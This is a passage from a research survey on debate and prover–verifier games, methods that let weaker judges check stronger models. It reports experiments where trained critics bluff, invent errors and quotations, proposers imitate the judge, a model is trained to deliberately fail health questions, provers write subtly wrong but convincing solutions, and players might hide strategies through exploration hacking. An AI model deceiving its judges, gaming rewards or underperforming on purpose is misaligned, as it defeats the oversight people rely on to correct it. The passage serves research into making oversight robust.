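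They also found a likely reason why hacking spreads so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from the answer key carried over much less well to new problems, but learning to please the judge suffered less. Each problem needs its own mathematics, while a judge may make the same kind of mistake on all of them. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and use it on all the others.

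### The word limit

All the debate results above depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on the critique. If the critic exceeds the limit, it loses reward in proportion to the excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in such runs. They now think debate training leads to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

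The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before writing and can tailor its attack, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The post treats this as partly desirable, since it forces the proposer to be thoroughly convincing. But even with a word limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

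Training was similar under all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive under the 150-word limit and sometimes dominated the game. Some errors also take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge may miss an error that the critic can't explain. This may matter little in mathematics contests, but it could matter a great deal in a long research report.

### Weaker judges and dishonest players

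Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on the debate. With this weaker judge, adding a critic improved both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy, and letting the proposer rebut the critique improved both further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

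This result looks less reassuring in the transcripts than in the averages. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, so the extra turn helped even though neither player argued well.

Another test was to tell the players to cheat. One prompt told the proposer to solve the problem in private and then hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong answer. At first the proposer obeyed, though not always skilfully, and it once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." It soon stopped following the prompt as training continued, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem properly was the easier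 way to win.

A critic told to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with a normal critic.

The reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. The usual prompt described the critic as an honest broker who should confirm a correct solution, and early in training the critic often did so. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest possible case against the solution, because its reward depended only on votes against the proposer.

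Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a mild test. Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran a harder test with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Wells and colleagues used. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then trained it through self-play debate with an instruction to keep failing on health questions. Its accuracy recovered quickly on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. The choice of judge made little difference.

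The judges usually penalised the model's attempts to fail, so it did not manage this by deceiving them. Training on other subjects had stopped improving its performance on health, and only 14% of the training questions were about health. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, performance on health and on other subjects recovered at the same rate. Debate training may therefore weaken an instruction to fail only if it includes enough of the questions that trigger the instruction.

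### Remedies that did not help

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to curb hacking without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. Seeing a correct solution was meant to help the judge spot a wrong one, but the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness, and the model exploited them faster than before. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model put more effort into the format and less into the mathematics.

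Neither debates against a frozen critic nor debates that allowed draws did better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Evidence from Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, suggests otherwise. Without training any models, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then used a weaker judge's scores to calculate what would happen if each player picked its best of several attempts.

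On programming problems, picking the solution the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed the drop in accuracy. Also picking the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on programming or the two other kinds of task.

The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does, because a proposer that trains against a frozen critic has time to learn to exploit what that critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suggest that training the critic may help only once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained one. They also note that picking among samples can't reveal a trick that works across all problems, like the imaginary verdicts in Kenton's runs.

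In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it had to get the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may give too noisy a signal to learn from, or it may tend to stick with its initial verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones as a condition for a critic to help, but that ability is evidently not enough to persuade a judge.

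### A critic that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct for both debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. In the shorter version of their game, the critic replies once to the proposal. The longer version adds an answer from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. As in the DeepMind experiment, they compared debate with two alternatives, one in which the proposer faces the judge without a critic and one that trains on the answer key.

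The researchers used a plain policy gradient. They ran eight debates per problem and compared proposers and critics only with others in the same role, so neither role's rewards distorted the other's baseline. They estimate that a 100-step run cost about $250, which makes this kind of experiment affordable outside a large company.

With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the answer key. When the judge was a stronger model, the same Qwen model used for the debaters, the results of the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could already distinguish correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could help little.

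In the longer game, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became far less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by saying it was not a complete proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. The critic also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and reject it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same tactics also misled the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

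The results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. The claim that debate improves proposals more than a judge alone does is therefore tentative. The evidence for bluffing is firmer because the bluffing appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts.

### Why the judges fared differently

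| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Similar to the American Invitational | Hardest levels of MATH |
| Length of critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens a turn |
| Last word | Critic, unless there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four, pooled | One random seed |

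Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. The Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training, which they believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its responses to 768 tokens, making it worse at the task. If most solutions are right, a critic finds few real mistakes and can win more often only by inventing them. This probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton's own critic also came to dominate the game when it had no word limit, on problems that the policy still often got wrong.

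The evidence for word limits is stronger, because Kenton and colleagues saw the critic take over without one. Wells's limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, several times what Kenton's critic could use, and Wells's critic had two turns in the longer game. But Kenton's runs without a limit were preliminary, and the two experiments differ in many other ways. Running Wells's game with a 100-word limit would test this directly.

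Wells and colleagues attribute judge hacking to the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains by persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. Kenton's critic had the same incentive and usually spoke last too, yet the standard judge remained reliable, so these rules do not always lead to judge hacking. They seem to matter more when the judge is weak. Kenton's weakened judge did better when the proposer spoke last, but the rebuttal also gave the judge more to read, so the speaking order may not explain the improvement. Wells and colleagues suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

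A stronger judge also helps somewhat, since the weaker version of the judge degraded faster in both experiments. But in Wells's runs, even a judge as capable as the debaters degraded, so more capability may only delay the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) likewise found that language-model judges given no examples were easy to exploit with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

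The judge's instructions may matter too. Kenton's judge was told to rule only on the final answer and to expect the critic to look for flaws even in a correct solution. If only the answer counts, a complaint that the proof is incomplete should carry little weight, but such complaints worked well on Wells's judge. Wells and colleagues wonder whether a clearer standard for the judge would reduce the hacking.

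### Better proposals from a worse judge

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects much of its correct work. Training compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem, so a general fall in the acceptance rate cancels out. Learning depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than incorrect ones.

Suppose that 70% of proposals are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts drops from 81% to 48%, and the Matthews coefficient drops from 0.53 to 0.21. Right proposals still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the proposer learns in the right direction more slowly.

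If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the difference shrinks to zero and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This may partly explain the failure of Kenton's runs without a word limit, but it doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed instead of staying flat.

Judge hacking by the proposer does more direct damage. If imitating the judge's voice wins votes for both right and wrong solutions, training reinforces the imitation and weakens the incentive to solve the problem. A critic that suppresses this behaviour can therefore be useful even if it is dishonest itself.

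Kenton and colleagues similarly argue for judging debate by its proposals. Like Irving and colleagues, they keep only the opening answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the proposer ends up giving correct and well-behaved answers.

Using the same network as proposer and critic creates a difficulty. According to the post, the main reason to use debate is to stop mistakenly rewarded bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. Yet whenever a bluff fools the judge, training rewards the shared model for bluffing. Neither experiment tested whether this habit stays confined to the critic's role or spreads. Using separate networks for the two roles would double the memory needed.

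A dishonest critic would also cause problems if people used debates to check a model's work after training, which the post suggests as a possible use. A critic that could persuade the judge to reject correct work would trigger many false alarms, and people might start to ignore them.

Wrong verdicts are also a concern in theory. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debate as a sequence of yes-or-no questions on which the debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. For any number $d$ above 1, they construct a learning problem in which the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least some constant times $d \times k$ mistakes on that problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer key with $k$ errors,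 those errors add close to $k$ mistakes when $k$ is large.

This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much damage bluffing will do in mathematics. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but two opposing debaters can never learn. A critic trying to win has no reason to choose the arguments that would teach the proposer most.

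## Prover–estimator debate: a theoretical guarantee tried in training

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's mistake, because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the wrong step, and then the case for honesty in debate no longer holds.

### Obfuscated arguments

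Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

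The honest debater can only guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed right every time.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in human debates about physics, and found they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To do so, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. A debater with a wrong answer soon has many plausible false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

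The judge can't simply distrust arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument must have a mistake somewhere. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks turns out fine. In the large-number example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are much harder to find than errors in a short proof. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in the physics debates. The honest arguments were long too. Two that they wrote out had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

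They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. This requires the argument either to be short or to have so much support that its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong.

### How the protocol works

Doubly-efficient debate, from the 2023 paper, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which gives up the main saving that debate offers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting into subclaims but no longer require the second player to find the flaw. That player, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

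1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
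4. The protocol draws a true-or-false value for each subclaim from those probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then hold.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2. In the last round, human judgement settles the claim directly.

The prover's reward in each round is

$$w \cdot a \cdot (m - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and $m$ is 1 if the claim holds in the draw and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's choice $a$ is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight $w$ grows from round to round, and the estimator receives the negative of the prover's reward. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim holds 80% of the time. A prover that answered "too low" earns $0.5w$ on average.

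In the ten-range example, the estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9, assuming exactly one of the ten is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the check. If the prover challenges a randomly chosen subclaim's estimate as too low and the judge rules on that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. To do better, it would have to identify the range that contains the factor.

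### Stability

A dishonest estimator can also use the same estimates against some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them, the estimator can assign probability 0 to the main claim and 0.9 to each subclaim. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on any subclaim the prover might pick.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. In an argument with stability parameter $\rho$, errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in each subclaim's probability shift the main claim's probability by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$. If any six of the ten were enough, the main claim would lose its support only when at least five subclaims failed together. Errors of 0.1 could then shift its probability by at most 0.2, so $\rho = 2$.

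The weight on the reward grows by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so a small error exposed late still outweighs whatever the prover lost earlier. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, the argument with spare support needs roughly 32 debates and the one without needs roughly 100,000, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

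The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability by changes in conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the values of others. In the example, the estimator gives the tenth subclaim a probability of 0.9 on its own but 0 if the first nine are true. Three computer scientists who became co-authors found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version of July 2026 instead limits the errors in each subclaim's own probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later theory paper, studies this corrected condition, which is equivalent to a known measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can flip its output.

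### What the theorem promises

The guarantee has two halves. Completeness concerns a prover that knows the correct answer to the question and to every subclaim, and has a stable argument. Against any estimator, however powerful, its expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on all but a small fraction of questions. Soundness concerns an arbitrary prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that holds its average reward below

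$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is how often the prover answers correctly, and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks if the estimator uses more computation. With $\rho = 2$ and five rounds, an honest prover can secure 1/64, while a prover that is right half the time can be held to little more than 1/128.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If the only arguments a prover can find are unstable, it loses even when its answer is right, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but the protocol still doesn't solve the problem of recognising a long, correct argument in which every step matters. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that software can check and use the protocol for looser, evidence-based ones.

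Together, the two halves imply a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays its best reply. If the prover commits first, and nearly all questions have stable arguments whose subclaims the prover can answer, then it answers almost every question correctly in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a way to train one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run". The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For training, they recommend updating the estimator several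 times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a near-best reply.

### What a safety case needs from training

Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this protocol in mind when they wrote the 2025 safety case sketch described in the background section. Their argument depends on three things that the theorem can't establish.

The safety case needs training to converge to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by switching to any other strategy. A developer can see that returns from further training are diminishing, but this shows only that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either player. There is only weak evidence that gradient training finds a global one. Algorithms can quickly compute equilibria for games small enough to write out as a table, but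 a debate between language models is far larger. A model may also have learned something from many examples that it cannot turn into a step-by-step argument.

The models must also explore. A model might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. If a debater never raises certain good counterarguments, training can look finished when it isn't. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the estimator probably had no strong replies left to discover. UK AISI regards the lack of reliable exploration guarantees as a major gap.

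Finally, the human judgements at the end of each debate must be largely free of shared biases, because training would reinforce those biases just as it reinforces a model judge's systematic mistakes. Developers could compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics, but the results might not hold for questions without known answers. In practice, a model would simulate the human judge, which adds another possible source of systematic error.

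### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of the protocol. The questions came from QuALITY, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two separately trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B played prover and estimator. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which stood in for human judgement and decided by majority vote over repeated checks.

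The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). An estimate of 0.9 scores $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$ if the claim is true and $(0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.81$ if it is false. An estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so an estimator that always answers 0.5 can improve only by learning which claims are more likely to be true.

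The estimator learned by supervised training on the oracle's labels for the subclaims, whereas in the theory its reward is the negative of the prover's. The prover learned through GRPO, with rewards for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers, and a penalty for moving away from its starting model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score may have improved slightly at first but kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed near 0.6. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims were true, so 0.6 could be no better than always giving the more common answer. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion run took four days for 120 iterations.

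A transcript from the 3-billion run shows what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and its second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it could see the whole passage.

### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", meaning that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something gradient training can learn. Their evidence doesn't establish this conclusion.

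The prover received an update only every fifth iteration, and the main run had at most 100 iterations, so the prover had at most 20 updates. A policy that has barely changed can't show where the incentives lead. Finding a structural mismatch would require players that clearly got better at earning their rewards without becoming more truthful. The abstract describes players that converge to degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that stays close to its starting model has not converged to a new strategy.

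The lack of improvement with larger models is slight evidence against scale as the explanation, but those runs were also short, and 8 billion parameters is still small for judging claims about a long story. Guan and Hou list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. They also describe the oracle's rewards as noisy and only weakly related to correctness, which could prevent learning under almost any set of rules. The proposers and critics in the mathematics experiments did learn from gradient training, so debate in general does not prevent learning, though those games had no estimator and did not split claims into subclaims.

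The experiment also did not test the protocol's main purpose, since Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation or build arguments with hidden flaws. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and a debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but report no results for either, so it is unclear whether the estimator's probabilities helped or hurt.

The experiment shows that the theorem's assumptions do not hold automatically. The prover must be able to split a claim into relevant parts, and the estimator must be able to learn which parts are likely to be true. These models could do neither reliably, and the training did not teach them to. The proof gives a separate reason to worry about whether the estimator can learn this, since its method of finding the estimator requires knowing the truth.

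Guan and Hou propose building up to the full game in stages:

1. Test the oracle on simple claims that software can check, and continue only if its labels are stable.
2. Prompt an untrained prover for subclaims, measure whether they bear on the claims above them, and keep the good ones.
3. Train the estimator on those subclaims until its Brier score improves on new examples.
4. Freeze the estimator and restrict the prover to a few types of subclaim, such as quoting evidence or stating that one claim follows from another, to see whether the added structure makes learning easier.
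5. Train both players together, with many estimator updates for each prover update, a lower learning rate for the prover and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.
6. Test the trained players on deep arguments with hidden flaws that are expensive to find.

This order would make a failure much easier to interpret, because each stage checks something that the next one needs. The fifth stage could repeat the original problem, because a slower prover with a stronger penalty will hardly change unless it also gets many more than 20 updates. The last stage will also need different questions, since an estimator that can read the whole QuALITY passage can look up most of what the prover claims. Factoring would be a better source of questions, because the experimenter can multiply two primes and know exactly where the flaw is, while neither player has a practical way to find it.

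## Prover–verifier games: solutions that a weaker model can check

In a prover–verifier game, a strong model, the prover, sends a solution or a piece of evidence, and a weaker model, the verifier, accepts or rejects it. Training improves both models, and the main purpose is for the verifier to learn which claims to believe. Guan and Hou's estimator was supposed to learn this too, but it barely did.

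In debate before a frozen judge, the opponent's role is to expose misleading arguments. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier reads a single prover's message and must find any flaw itself, using what it learned from earlier attempts to fool it. The verifier can learn this only if the experimenter knows which earlier messages were misleading, so the method needs known correct answers during training, a requirement debate was meant to avoid.

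### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth, so their goals conflict only when the correct answer is "no". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the prover's loss is $-\log p$.

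Completeness here means some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and soundness means no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". Whether the game's equilibria have these properties depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

Their smallest task shows why. The prover sees a single bit, and the verifier must say whether it is a 1. The prover can send the message "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can always send one of several blank messages that prove nothing. The sensible test is to say "yes" only to the message "1". If the verifier commits to this test, the prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever it can, and the verifier is always right.

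Now suppose the prover commits first, and promises to send "1" whenever the bit is 1. The verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of, say, 99% after that message and 1% otherwise. With both bits equally common, the prover's average loss is about 2.3, nearly all of it from the zeros. If the prover always sends the same blank message instead, the verifier can do no better than 50%, and the prover's loss drops to 0.69. So the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". (The guarantee for prover–estimator debate also has the prover commit first, but that prover chooses its own answer and doesn't always argue for "yes".)

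They analysed eight orderings, which also differ in when the players see the question:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the question appears, and the prover commits after the verifier (two orderings) | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | Good tests are equilibria, but so is ignoring the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover hides all information |
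| Verifier sees the question before committing (four orderings) | The verifier just adopts the right answer to that question and never learns a test |

The simultaneous game has a bad equilibrium in which the prover sends only noise and the verifier ignores every message. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore a useful message and would learn nothing from reading noise.

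### Attacking a frozen verifier

Working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the players in alternation, as in the simultaneous game, and then checked whether the verifier had found a sound test. High accuracy during training doesn't show that the test is sound, because a verifier may do well by relying on an accidental pattern in the prover's messages. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by using an optimiser to adjust the messages directly.

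Besides the bit task, another experiment used small images, each a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign in one of the two colours. The verifier could look at only part of the image and had to report the colour of the plus. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when its colour was the one the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected it.

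On both tasks, the verifier accepted every true case and rejected every false one when it faced the retrained prover. Against directly optimised messages, it still rejected 99% of false cases on the image task. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true case, but the attacks fooled it on every false one. Anil and colleagues label these rejection rates precision, but a verifier that accepts every true case can't have a precision of zero, so they must be specificity, the share of false cases rejected.

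The cooperative verifier's training never required it to detect false messages. The successful verifiers withstood the attacks that the researchers tried, but they may still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing set to avoid running short of training data. The prover now had to work out an answer as well as justify it, and the verifier estimated whether the solution was correct.

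Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), pretraining the prover took roughly a thousand times as much computing power as pretraining the verifier. The same prover model played either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

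In each round, the researchers first used supervised training to teach the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then froze it and trained the prover against it with PPO. Both models restarted from their original weights in the next round, but the verifier's training data now included the latest prover's solutions, so a wrong solution that had scored well in one round became a labelled example of a wrong solution in the next.

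The reward that worked best uses $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the top solution is correct, it earns 1.5. If the second is wrong, it earns −0.5. The last two score below the average, so they earn −1 even if they are correct. A correct solution therefore earns a positive reward only if it is more convincing than average.

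Putting correctness first worked worse, although it seems more natural. That reward gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role, and the sneaky prover learned to be wrong faster than it learned to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could tell which prover had written a solution without checking the mathematics. A tiny classifier trained to tell the roles apart supports this explanation. It succeeded throughout training with the correctness-first reward, but was close to guessing by the last round with the better reward.

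### Harder to fool

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one, and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. Exploits generally took more steps to find with each round. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

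Training ran into problems both when the prover was far larger than the verifier and when the two were the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repeated phrases about "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily simulate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have prevented both problems.

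Meanwhile, the sneaky solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, then claimed that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, getting 75 for the father's age. To catch that mistake, a checker has to compare the solution with the wording of the problem.

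### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements, leaving out four contractors whose answers were no better than chance.

For comparison, OpenAI also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

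People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. Training thus preserved legibility while the prover's accuracy rose. The "improvement" in the paper's title is relative to earlier rounds and to training on correctness alone. The comparison leaves out problems that a prover always solved or always failed, about a third in each round.

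The evidence that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to check is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The abstract states the result as a finding, although Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The same pilot included provers that had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers trained with them became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but people did not find the solutions significantly easier to judge. If that result holds up, a verifier can become harder to fool without the prover's solutions becoming clearer to people.

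### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less often correct than those of a prover trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy improved about half as much, according to OpenAI. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, but they suspected that their method overstated it because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its work into a readable proof.

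Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky version tried to make wrong answers convincing. On similar grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
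| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. This follows fairly directly from the design, because the reward penalises any change of answer. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

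The 22.3% figure probably overstates the loss from the ordinary method. Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model than OpenAI's, and their ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss. In Kenton's debates, the players reasoned in private before writing for the judge. A prover that did the same might avoid much of the loss without a separate translator, but Kim and Lee leave that experiment for future work.

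A readable proof also doesn't have to reflect how the model found the answer. That is fine for checking the answer, but someone who wants to monitor the model's reasoning needs the original reasoning text to be legible. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied this text from 12 openly available models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They showed progressively longer portions of it to two small models and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer.

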